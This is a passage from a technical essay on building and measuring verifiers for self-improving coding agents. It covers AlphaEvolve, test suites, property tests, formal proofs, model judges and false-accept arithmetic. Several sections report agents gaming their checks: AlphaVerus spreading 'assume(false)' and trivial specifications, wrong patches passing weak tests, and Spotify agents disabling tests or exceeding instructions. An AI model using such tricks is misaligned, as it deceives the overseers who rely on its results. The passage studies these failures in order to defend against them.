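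$$M_{abc}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_{ia}\,v_{ib}\,w_{ic}\quad\text{for all } a,b,c,$$

where the fixed array *M* records which products of entries belong in which entry of the answer. The numbers *u* and *v* say which entries to combine before the *i*-th multiplication, and *w* says where its result goes. The evaluator rounds all of them to integers or half-integers, which rules out a solution that is only approximately right. If the equation then holds exactly, the method works for every pair of matrices, and nobody has to try it on examples.

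This evaluator also measures partial progress. It returns the smallest *k* that the candidate program reached and the share of random starts that reached it, so a program that gets to 49 more often scores higher even before any program gets to 48. Novikov and colleagues tested how much building on earlier programs matters by making the models start from the original program every time, and the results were worse on both problems they tried. AlphaEvolve beat the best known method for 14 matrix sizes.

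On more than 50 other open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. One improvement was in the kissing problem, which asks how many equal, non-overlapping spheres can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. To check this, a program only has to confirm that every sphere touches the central one and that none of the 175,528 pairs overlap, which is far easier than finding the arrangement.

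### Faster kernels and better scheduling

A kernel runs on far more inputs than anyone can test, so a checker has to compare the new kernel with the old one on sample inputs. It also has to allow a small difference between their outputs, because rounding means that adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. A kernel that goes wrong only on unusually large numbers could pass.

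Novikov and colleagues faced this problem when AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code for FlashAttention, a routine for the core computation of most language models. The evaluator compared each candidate with the original on random inputs. The kernel became 32% faster, and the steps before and after it became 15% faster. Random tests were good enough to guide the search, but human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs.

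Limiting what the agent may change can avoid the problem altogether. For a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, AlphaEvolve could change only how the kernel divides large matrices into blocks. This affects speed but not the mathematical operation, so correctness wasn't in question. The team collected matrix sizes from real users, optimized on half of them and used the other half to test whether the gain generalized. The kernel became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. Based on those figures, the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of training time. A developer who timed only the kernel could greatly overestimate the benefit, which is one reason to measure the whole system at intervals.

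*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to computing on encrypted data. Here too, correctness comes before speed, and only top-ranked programs that are also correct go back into the database.

AlphaEvolve's work on Google's data centers also kept the agent away from anything that could break. A job may need a lot of processor capacity and little memory, or the reverse, and a poor choice of machine leaves one of the two unused. AlphaEvolve found this rule for scoring machines:

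$$\text{score}=-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right),$$

where *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. If a job would take half of each on one machine, that machine scores −3. If it would take 80% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory on another, the score is −5.25, so the scheduler prefers the first. The rule ranks only machines that can run the job, and a bad version would waste capacity without sending jobs where they don't fit.

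The team still had to measure how much capacity the rule saves. The loop used a simulator with past workloads, and the team then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the loop had not seen. After Google introduced the rule everywhere, measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Because each measurement used data closer to real use than the last, the company found out with fairly little effort that the simulator had been a good guide.

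A gain can also be real but redundant. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, and the chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Software used later in the design process found the same saving independently.

Google has since used AlphaEvolve much more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a company post about the system's first year, describes it as a regular tool in the design of the next generation of those chips. In the Spanner database, the system cut the extra data written to storage by 20%. In genomics, it reduced the errors of a model that corrects DNA sequences by 30%. For electricity grids, it raised the share of problems for which a model found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. The logistics company FM Logistic found routes 10.4% more efficient. These are Google's or its customers' own figures. Some come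 from evaluations that look more like benchmarks than exact checks, since a DNA model's error rate depends on which sequences it is tested on.

In July, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced the general release of AlphaEvolve in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, the code a customer submits should already work correctly and need improvement only on measures the customer specifies. The feedback loop therefore excludes the hardest part of many software projects, which is getting the program to do what people want.

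### Changes to the agent's own harness

Suppose an agent adds a step to its own harness that reruns all tests after every edit. A checker can confirm that the new code compiles, runs the tests, and reports the results accurately. The agent may still solve fewer tasks, because it now spends most of its time budget running tests. Whether the change helps depends on how the language model uses it and on the tasks that come up, and no specification of the code covers either. In Xu's experiment, where the acceptance rule relied on checks of this kind and ignored the score, GPT-5.6 Luna ended with a worse harness than it started with.

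SATLUTION shows the same difference inside a single system. Besides the solver, the agent rewrites part of its own rulebook, which lists forbidden coding patterns and lessons from earlier failures. The proof checker can reject a faulty solver, but it doesn't test whether a new rule is useful. If a rule bans a technique that would have helped, every later solver can still pass. The only way to evaluate the rules is to run the loop for many rounds and compare how well the solvers do, much as one would with a benchmark. In an early 20-round trial that Yu and colleagues ran without their handwritten rules, seven rounds failed and eight produced much slower solvers. Agents that had only self-written rules also did consistently worse.

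Even if an agent only designs sorting networks, which a checker can judge exactly, the developer still needs many runs on networks of several sizes to compare two harnesses. A harness that found a smaller network on one run may have been lucky. The exact checker avoids the faulty tests that affect SWE-bench, but it doesn't remove this sampling error. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) makes the same distinction, with exact verifiers for artifacts and held-out tasks for changes to the system's harness.

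A checker is still worth having here because it takes much less time to run than the benchmark. For example, the DGM's short first test screened out agents that could no longer edit code before they used up hours of evaluation.

### How much software work is easy to check

In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, Jason Wei (2025) observes that many tasks, such as sudoku puzzles, are far easier to verify than to solve. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. He expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five.

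Wei discusses training a model, where each verdict is used to adjust the model's weights, but much of his argument also applies to a loop that edits programs. Fast checks allow more attempts, and graded scores show which attempts to build on. His list therefore overlaps with the questions about coverage, cost and partial progress. It does not separately include keeping the checker out of the agent's reach, although a verdict that closely tracks quality at first may stop doing so once the agent learns to influence it.

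Wei also explains why AlphaEvolve can do without a benchmark. In ordinary machine learning, a system has to work on new examples, so fitting the training examples too closely is a failure. In a search for one better matrix-multiplication method, the problem used for the search is the only one that matters, so, as Wei puts it, train equals test. That holds for the 48-multiplication method but not for the scheduling rule, which has to work on future jobs.

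AlphaEvolve and SATLUTION are good evidence that loops can make progress on tasks like these. Wei's broader evidence, that AI has solved most benchmarks so far, is weaker. He notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If researchers mostly build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to check, success on them can't show how AI does on tasks that are harder to check.

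A serious objection is that easily checked tasks may be a small and unrepresentative part of software work. Wei gives Instagram as an example of a website that takes a team years to build but that any layperson can quickly verify. A layperson can see within a minute that photos load, but it takes much more to establish that private photos stay private when someone is trying to get at them, or that the site will survive ten times as many users. Those requirements cover all inputs, including hostile ones, so testing a few inputs proves little. Many other requirements, such as code that a new colleague can understand, are not written down. OpenAI's audits found that even where programmers have written tests for real issues, many of those tests are faulty.

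Writing the checker can also be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, a field where checking should be easy. The experts spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead the system to valid solutions, and they discovered many of the details only after seeing the first results. A team with an ordinary business application would probably find this harder, since its users may disagree about what they want and change their minds.

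Wei's partial answer is that effort spent beforehand can make a task easier to verify. Checking someone's code by reading it is slow, but with good test cases it takes seconds. Once a team has built a checker, it can use it on every later candidate. A small share of software can also account for a large share of computing. Few programmers write schedulers or matrix kernels, but those programs run constantly, and saving 0.7% of Google's computing resources is worth a great deal.

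The objection still seems right about scope. Success on kernels and solvers is a good reason to use checkers for those tasks, but only weak evidence that an agent is getting better at software work in general. Gains can fail to carry over even between coding benchmarks, as they did in the rerun of the HGM. Most real projects include both work that a checker can verify and work that it can't. In a payroll system, a checker can confirm that every payslip adds up and that a faster version gives the same totals as the old one, but only the people who fill in a new form can tell the team whether it is easier to use.

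## Choosing the kind of verifier

Once a developer knows which part of a project a checker can judge, the next choice is what kind of checker to build. Code agents mostly use five kinds, and a function that merges overlapping intervals shows how they differ. The function takes a list of intervals, such as the hours for which people have booked a meeting room, and returns the same hours without overlaps. Given [1, 3], [2, 6] and [8, 10], it should return [1, 6] and [8, 10]. Its specification has three conditions:

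1. Each output interval starts no later than it ends.
2. Each output interval ends before the next one starts.
3. A number lies in some output interval exactly when it lies in some input interval.

The intervals include fractions, so [1, 2] and [3, 4] stay separate because neither contains 2.5. The intervals [1, 4] and [4, 5] both contain 4, so they merge into [1, 5].

| Kind | How it reaches a verdict | What a pass guarantees | When to choose it |
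|---|---|---|---|
| Example-based tests | Runs the program on fixed inputs with known answers | Right answers on those inputs | As a first check on almost anything |
| Property-based tests | Generates many inputs and checks a rule on each output | The rule held for every input tried | When a right answer is easy to recognize |
| Reference program | Runs a trusted program on the same inputs and compares | Agreement on those inputs | When a working program already exists |
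| Certificates and proofs | Checks an argument supplied with the output or the program | That output, or every output, meets the formal specification | When mistakes are costly and the specification is short and stable |
| Language-model judge | A model reads the change and gives an opinion | Nothing definite | For requirements that are hard to put into code |

### Example-based tests

A programmer might write four example tests for the merging function. The first two use [1, 3], [2, 6], [8, 10] and the touching pair [1, 4], [4, 5]. The third checks that [1, 2] and [5, 6] come back unchanged, and the fourth that an empty list stays empty. The tests run in milliseconds, and a failure points straight to the case that went wrong. But this Python function passes all four:

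```python
def merge(intervals):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = end    # wrong if the old end was later
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The function sorts the intervals by start and extends the latest merged interval whenever the next one overlaps it. But it always replaces the merged interval's end with the next interval's end, even when that end is earlier. Given [1, 10] and [2, 3], it wrongly returns [1, 3], so a room booked until 10 looks free from 3. None of the four examples has one interval inside another, so no test fails.

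Gaps like this are common in real test suites. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026), a study led by the data company Snowflake, audited 21,099 software tasks of the kind used for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its patch passes the tests. Of these, 17,861 met the usual quality check, which is that the tests fail on the original code and pass after the real fix. An agent then wrote plausible but wrong patches for these tasks and ran the tests on them. In 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong patch earned full reward. For example, one issue asks for a class called EnumMeta to be renamed EnumType. A single line that makes EnumType a second name for the old class passes all 20 tests without renaming anything. The audit also found 1,233 tasks with the opposite fault, where the tests required behavior that the issue never mentioned.

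The 30% isn't a false-accept rate, because tests that let one wrong patch through may stop most others. A language model did the auditing, so some of the labels may also be wrong. The training experiment that followed makes the finding more credible. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks, then trained a small model on 4,889 of them twice, once with each version of the tests. With the stronger tests, the model solved 59.1% of held-out SWE-bench Verified problems after 200 steps, while its best score in 350 steps with the original tests was 55.5%. The model appeared to do better on the training tasks with the original tests, solving 40.9% of them on all eight attempts by step 250, compared with 29.0% with the stronger tests. Most of the paper's comparisons rest on a single run, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The experiment changed a model's weights,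 but loose tests can similarly mislead a loop that edits programs.

More examples help only if someone thinks of the right inputs and their correct outputs. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that test suites written by language models caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the models were given inputs that trigger the fault and a description of the intended behavior. The study used only the hardest faults, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary ones.

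### Property-based tests

A property-based test checks outputs against a rule instead of fixed answers. A generator produces valid inputs, and an oracle checks whether each output is acceptable. For the merging function, the generator draws pairs of numbers and puts the smaller number first. The oracle checks the three conditions. For the third, it collects every endpoint in the input and output, then tests each endpoint and the midpoint between each pair of neighboring endpoints. These points are enough because each list's coverage can change only at its endpoints. The verdict is therefore exact for each input tested, though the test covers only a sample of possible inputs.

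The faulty function fails almost immediately. Two intervals with four different random endpoints are equally likely to be separate, partly overlapping or nested, so the chance that 100 random pairs include no nested pair is $(2/3)^{100}$, or about 2 in a billion billion. Hypothesis, a widely used Python library for such tests, tries 100 inputs by default and then simplifies any input that fails. Here it might simplify the input to [0, 2] and [1, 1], for which the function returns [0, 1].

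A poor generator can still miss a simple mistake. Suppose a different version of the function wrongly keeps touching intervals apart, and the generator draws endpoints between 0 and a million. The chance that any of 100 random pairs of intervals touches exactly is about 1 in 7,500. The example test with [1, 4] and [4, 5] catches this mistake every time, and a generator that draws endpoints from 0 to 10 would catch it too.

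An incomplete rule is a more serious problem. If the oracle checks only the first two conditions, a function that always returns an empty list passes. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test that checks only whether a list is sorted accepts a routine that drops elements. Models make such mistakes when they write the rules. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) cites earlier work in which model-written properties were often false or trivial, such as that a function returns the right type of value.

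Recent results are more encouraging. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) introduced a bug-hunting agent for Python code, which Naziri and colleagues later used on ten programs, including PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's. Maintainers have so far confirmed 65 of the other 136 and rejected 3. In the agent's original evaluation, with an older model, its developers judged only 28 of 50 sampled alarms to be real bugs. A loop that acted on all 50 without review would have treated correct behavior as wrong 22 times.

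These tests take little compute to run. Most of the effort goes into writing the generator, since a random string is almost never a valid database query or C program.

### Comparison with a reference program

Sometimes a developer already has a program that gives the right answers but is too slow or hard to maintain. For merging intervals, it could be a routine that replaces any two intervals that share a number with one interval from the earlier start to the later end, and repeats until no such pair remains. This is slow on long lists but hard to get wrong. The checker runs this program and the agent's program on the same random lists, then sorts the results and compares them.

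If the verifier compares the program's output with a reference, the developer doesn't have to state any property, which helps a lot with complicated programs. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, 41% of the agent's oracles compared the output with that of another run or another implementation. But any bug in the reference becomes part of the definition of "correct". A comparison can also reject good candidates when the specification allows several answers, as with the customers of the same age in the sorting example.

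In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes using a reference in a much larger project early in 2026. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch, producing 100,000 lines of code in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and other feedback. He writes that the verifier must be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem.

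At first, ordinary compiler tests were enough, since each agent could work on a different failing test. That division of work failed when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which either works as a whole or doesn't. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files compiled with the new compiler, and further builds could narrow it down. If one file in 1,024 is at fault and each build halves the number of files it could be, ten builds find it. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were combined, and finding those took an extra search.

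The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But agreement with GCC showed only that the compiled programs worked. They ran less efficiently than programs GCC compiled with all its optimizations off, even though Carlini had assigned one agent to make them efficient. A review from Modular, a company that builds AI software, compared the compiler to a competent textbook implementation that lacks years of refinement.

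### Certificates and formal proofs

A certificate is extra output, such as the proofs that SAT solvers write, that lets a checker confirm a result without trusting the program that produced it. The merging function could list the input intervals it merged into each output interval. For [1, 6], the list would be [1, 3] and [2, 6]. The checker confirms that these start at 1, end at 6 and leave no gap. It also confirms that every input interval lies inside an output interval and that the output intervals don't touch. This check is fast and exact, but passing it shows only that the result is correct for that one input.

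A formal proof covers all valid inputs. Dafny is a programming language built for such proofs, Verus adds them to Rust, and Lean is a general proof assistant. In Dafny, the programmer states the requirements for the inputs (the precondition) and the output (the postcondition), and an automatic solver tries to prove that the code always meets the postcondition. The solver usually needs hints, especially loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop. For the merging function, one invariant is that the intervals merged so far cover exactly the same numbers as the inputs read so far. The faulty function breaks this invariant at the first nested interval, so the proof fails.

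The main obstacle used to be the labor of writing proofs, and models now do much of it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on writing programs with proofs from thousands of formal specifications. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. In *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), an agent could revise its work up to 20 times using the verifier's error messages. It solved 56.4% of 250 competition problems, while GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% with a single attempt at each.

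The proof is only as good as the specification. This Dafny program contains the first two conditions for merging intervals, but not the third:

```dafny
method Merge(xs: seq<(int, int)>) returns (ys: seq<(int, int)>)
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |ys| ==> ys[i].0 <= ys[i].1
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i].1 < ys[j].0
{
  ys := [];
}
```

The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. It is useless, but it passes verification because an empty list contains no intervals that could violate either condition. Adding the third condition solves this, but a small mistake in writing that condition can still let wrong programs pass. If it applies only to whole numbers, a program may turn [1, 2] and [3, 4] into [1, 4], because the input and output both cover 1, 2, 3 and 4. *VerusEval* (2026) notes that in the most extreme cases any program will verify, because no input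 satisfies the precondition or every output satisfies the postcondition.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, developed a way to detect many such gaps. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for each valid input. With $Q(x,y)$ meaning that output *y* satisfies the postcondition for input *x*, this is

$$|\{y : Q(x,y)\}| = 1 \quad\text{for every valid } x.$$

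To show that a specification is weak, their tool looks for a second program that also verifies but gives a different output for some input. In one benchmark task, the program must compute how many rungs a ladder needs so that no step is too long, but the postcondition requires only that the answer isn't negative. The tool found that a program returning 0 verifies, although the original program returns 462 on one input. The benchmark had labeled this specification strong, but 70.2% of its single-method specifications with that label turned out to be weak.

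A strong specification, one that allows few outputs, can still be wrong. For example, a rule that the output must always be empty allows exactly one output, whereas a SAT solver's specification correctly allows any satisfying assignment. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that only the user can ultimately determine whether a specification is correct.

Production-scale systems have the same problem. Silva and colleagues describe earlier research on IronFleet, a formally verified distributed system whose specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once. The researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, and the system still passed verification.

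A self-improving loop can make a single gap much worse. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, built a loop in which a Llama model translated Dafny programs into Verus, and translations that passed became examples for later rounds. The model translated the specifications too, so a program could verify without doing what the original did. Three filters guarded against this:

- A text search removed programs that used commands such as `assume(false)`, which makes the verifier accept anything that follows.
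- A second model call compared each translation with the original.
- An "exploit model" tried to satisfy the new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If the trivial program verified, the loop discarded the translation.

The exploit model could easily have exposed the weak merging specification. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran the loop on 100 programs without the filters, one translation with `assume(false)` entered the pool of examples, and the model was soon using the command in every program. After they banned the command, the model instead produced trivial specifications or used a rare setting that permits infinite loops.

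Llama was much weaker than current models, but writing specifications is still difficult. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to turn 581 programming problems into formal specifications. The best model got 77.8% right, and the other leading models got between 51% and 58%. Some specifications accepted wrong outputs, and others rejected correct ones.

Even an adequate specification of the output usually leaves out speed. Breen and colleagues ran the 127 verified programs from their easy and medium problems on the original competition tests. Only 38 passed, and the other 89 exceeded the time or memory limit. None gave a wrong answer, which is good evidence for the guarantee a proof provides. Converting Dafny to Python caused part of the slowness, but the agent also had no reason to prefer a fast algorithm to one that was easier to prove correct.

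### Language-model judges

A developer can also give a language model the specification and the changed code and ask whether the change is acceptable. This model judge might correctly identify that the merging function should keep the later of the two ends. It might also approve the function because the overall method is standard, and its answer may vary between runs. Because it doesn't run the code, it can miss faults that execution would reveal. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, a model judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that execution caught.

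A judge is useful for requirements that other checkers can't easily cover. If the agent fixes the merging function and also redesigns the booking page, every test of the function still passes, but a judge that sees the whole change can flag the redesign.

Spotify uses a judge mainly for this purpose. Its *Background Coding Agents* describes agents that make routine changes across thousands of software components. Formatting, build and test checks start automatically, depending on what the component contains. The judge runs last and receives only the change and the original instructions. Over thousands of sessions, it has rejected about a quarter of the changes, most often because the agent went beyond its instructions, for example by refactoring code or disabling unreliable tests. The agent then corrects itself about half the time, so roughly one session in eight ends with a rejected change.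 These figures don't measure how often the judge is right, which Spotify says it has yet to evaluate.

### Combining checks

Spotify runs quick automatic checks first and the judge last, which is a typical order. AxDafny uses a similar sequence for proofs. It first confirms that the agent hasn't removed any part of the original specification, then searches for commands that bypass the proof, then runs Dafny, and finally asks a model to look for tricks the other steps missed.

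A slower check should sometimes run before a faster one because it rejects more candidates. If the checks reject candidates independently, the average checking time is shortest when they run in increasing order of time taken divided by the share of candidates rejected. For example, a check that takes 20 seconds and rejects half of candidates should run before one that takes 1 second and rejects 1%, because it takes 40 seconds per rejection instead of 100.

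How much a second check adds depends on whether it catches what the first one misses. If a candidate has to pass both, the combined false-accept rate is

$$a = a_1 \times a_{2\mid 1},$$

where $a_1$ is the first check's false-accept rate and $a_{2\mid 1}$ is the share of the bad candidates passing the first check that also pass the second. If each check alone passes 10% of bad candidates and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get through both. If they overlook exactly the same candidates, 10% still get through. The second check also brings false rejects of its own. With two unrelated checks that each fail 5% of good candidates, the pair fails almost 10%.

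Checks easily share a blind spot when they have the same author. Suppose a model wrongly treats touching intervals as non-overlapping. It writes a merging function, example tests and a slow reference program, all of which keep [1, 4] and [4, 5] separate. The function passes the tests and agrees with the reference program on every input, even though it is wrong. A proof doesn't help either if the same model writes the specification.

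There is a little evidence of shared blind spots in practice. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025), one Claude model wrote example tests and property tests for 16 short functions with known faults. Each kind of test caught 11 faults, and together they caught 13. If the misses had been unrelated, about 1.6 faults would have escaped both kinds, but 3 did. The sample is too small to rule out chance.

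Checks can complement each other much better when they work in different ways. Naziri and colleagues compared the property-testing agent with two compiler fuzzers, which feed a compiler unusual programs until it crashes. One fuzzer found 23 crashes, the other found 4, and the agent found 4, with none in common. Most of the bugs the agent found across all ten programs were wrong results, which a fuzzer that only watches for crashes would have missed.

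## Measuring how far a verifier can be trusted

Even after combining several checks, a developer has to measure how many bad changes get past them to know the number. Most accepted changes can be bad even when the false-accept rate is low, if the agent proposes far more bad changes than good ones.

### From error rates to accepted changes

Let *p* be the share of proposals that are good. Out of *N* proposals, *Np* are good, and the verifier passes a share 1 − *r* of them. The other *N*(1 − *p*) are bad, and it passes a share *a* of those. *N* cancels out, which leaves

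$$\text{share of accepted changes that are good}=\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)\,a}.$$

A verifier's precision is the share of the changes it accepts that are good. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are good, and the verifier accepts 90 of the good ones. If it also accepts 10% of the 900 bad ones, that adds another 90, so half of the accepted changes are bad, even though the verifier judged 90% of all proposals correctly. At a false-accept rate of 1%, only 9 bad proposals get through, and about 9% of the accepted changes are bad.

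The false-reject rate matters much less here. Dividing the accepted good changes by the accepted bad ones gives

$$\frac{\text{good}}{\text{bad}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-r}{a}.$$

Cutting *r* from 10% to zero improves this ratio by only a ninth, while cutting *a* from 10% to 1% improves it tenfold.

The ratio gets worse as a loop uses up the easy improvements and good proposals become rarer. If only 1% of proposals are good, the verifier with *a* = 1% passes about as many bad changes as good ones. To keep the bad share of accepted changes below *f*, the developer needs

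$$a\le\frac{p(1-r)f}{(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

With *r* = 10% and *f* = 10%, the limit is about 1.1% when 10% of proposals are good, and 0.1% when 1% are. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) call this the contamination trap in *NOVA* and derive it for a model that retrains on whatever it accepts, where an accepted mistake can also make similar mistakes more likely later. The arithmetic also applies without retraining.

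The false-accept rate also depends on which model writes the candidates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured it for the tests of HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, by checking their results against a larger test set. The HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A stronger model's wrong programs are probably closer to being right, so they fail fewer tests. On easy tasks this matters little because most of the strong model's programs are correct. But in a self-improvement loop, good changes can be rare even when the model is strong. With 100 good proposals in 1,000 and *a* = 31%, the verifier would pass 279 bad changes alongside 90 good ones. A developer who switches to a new model therefore has to measure the verifier's false-accept rate again.

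### What retries do

A loop often gives the agent many attempts at the same problem. If each bad attempt passes with probability *a*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* bad attempts passes is

$$1-(1-a)^n.$$

If a problem is beyond the agent, any pass is a false accept. With a false-accept rate *a* of 1%, the chance of at least one false accept in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% would take a false-accept rate of about one in 2,000.

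When the agent sometimes succeeds, more attempts help up to a limit. Suppose the loop makes *n* attempts and randomly keeps one of those that pass. Iyengar's formula gives the chance that the kept attempt is correct as the verifier's precision multiplied by the chance that at least one attempt passes. With *p* = 10%, *r* = 10% and *a* = 1%, this is 59% after 10 attempts and 90% after 50, and it never exceeds the precision of 91%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines a verifier's gain as this limit minus the share of answers that are correct without the verifier. The gain is 81 percentage points in this example, but 40 at *a* = 10%.

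Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes long runs of retries riskier. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that an agent solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, and that false accepts are more likely on the hard ones that remain. If accepting a wrong program causes problems, extra attempts can do more harm than good. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes a similar effect when a model generates its own training data. With many samples, the model is likely to produce some answer that passes, even for a problem it can barely solve.

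Attempts may not be independent, which can make a false accept either less or more likely than the independence assumption predicts. An agent that submits the same bug 100 times to a deterministic checker has no better chance of passing than with one attempt. But an agent that learns from the verdicts has a better chance than independent attempts would give it. Suppose a sorting checker uses 20 fixed lists and shows the agent each list it got wrong, with the right answer. An agent that copies each answer into its program will pass after at most 20 failures, even if the program can't sort any other list. The same checker could have had a false-accept rate near zero when tested on unrelated bad programs. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) makes the general point that a verifier reliable on isolated candidates can accumulate false accepts once the generator adapts to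 its output.

Asking the verifier several times doesn't necessarily help either. Iyengar studied eight model judges on MATH-500, a set of math problems, and found that at least six of them accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one call raised the acceptance rate for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio (1 − *r*)/*a* therefore fell slightly, and the final results hardly changed. Majority voting helped more on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call, and the share of questions answered correctly rose by 1 to 5 percentage points.

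### Why plain accuracy misleads

A verifier's accuracy, the share of candidates it judges correctly, doesn't show whether it is useful. In the example with 100 good proposals and 900 bad ones, a verifier that rejects everything is 90% accurate but useless. One that misjudges 10% of the good proposals and 10% of the bad ones has the same accuracy, yet it raises the share of good changes from 10% among the proposals to 50% among those it accepts.

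Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{q-q_0}{1-q_0},\qquad q_0=vp+(1-v)(1-p).$$

Here *q* is the accuracy, *v* is the share of candidates the verifier passes, and *p* is again the share that are good. $q_0$ is the accuracy the verifier would be expected to have if it passed candidates at random at its usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the verifier with a 10% rate of each error, *q* = 0.90, *v* = 0.18 and *p* = 0.10, so $q_0$ = 0.756 and kappa is 0.59.

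The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two sets of labels, with pass counted as 1 and fail as 0. If *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of good and bad candidates that pass, and *FN* and *TN* the numbers of good and bad ones that fail, it equals

$$\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

It also runs up to 1, and a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0 by convention.

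| Verifier, tested on 100 good and 900 bad candidates | Accuracy | Kappa | Matthews correlation | Good share of accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 90% | 0 | 0 | Accepts none |
| *a* = 10%, *r* = 10% | 90% | 0.59 | 0.62 | 50% |
| *a* = 1%, *r* = 10% | 98% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 91% |

Both measures depend on the mix of good and bad candidates. With 500 of each, the verifier in the middle row would score 0.80 on both measures, so two verifiers are comparable only if they judged the same set of candidates.

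A single number also doesn't show whether a verifier tends to pass bad work or reject good work. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) defines a verifier's strength as its Matthews correlation with a trusted reference, and tests several verifiers on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents deal with a simulated customer and a database. A model judge scored 0.70, and a program that compared the agent's actions with an expected list scored 0.67. The judge passed 10% of the failed runs and rejected 21% of the successful ones, while the program passed 21% and rejected 12%. If a tenth of an agent's proposals were good, nearly half of the changes the judge accepted would be good, compared with about a third of those the program accepted. The test used only 20 tasks, so this difference could be due to chance, but it is still a good reason to report *a* and *r*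 separately.

### Testing a verifier on known candidates

To measure these rates, a developer needs candidates whose quality is already known. In *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues build them from a reference solution. They leave out one step or change a value slightly to make a near-miss, which should fail. They also make equivalents, which differ from the reference in some harmless way and should pass. They always include the empty submission, meaning the task exactly as the agent found it. The verifier and its candidates then go through five tests, which the paper calls gates:

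1. Run the reference solution. The verifier must accept it.
2. Check that the verifier accepts some candidates and rejects others.
3. Delete one check from the verifier and run the candidates again. At least one verdict must change.
4. Wherever a verdict contradicts the intended label, decide by hand whether the verifier or the candidate is at fault.
5. Repeat everything three times. No verdict may change.

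The deletion test shows whether the candidates are varied enough to reveal a missing check. The specification for merging intervals had three conditions: each output interval starts no later than it ends, each ends before the next one starts, and the output covers the same numbers as the input. A function that returns its input unchanged can fail only the second condition, and one that returns an empty list fails only the third. If the developer deletes either check, one of these functions starts to pass. Deleting the first check is harder to notice, because most programs that return a backwards interval such as [6, 1] also cover the wrong numbers and so fail the third condition anyway. To tell whether the first check works, the developer needs a candidate that returns something like [1, 6], [7, 6.5] and [8, 10], where the backwards interval covers no numbers and breaks neither of the other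 conditions.

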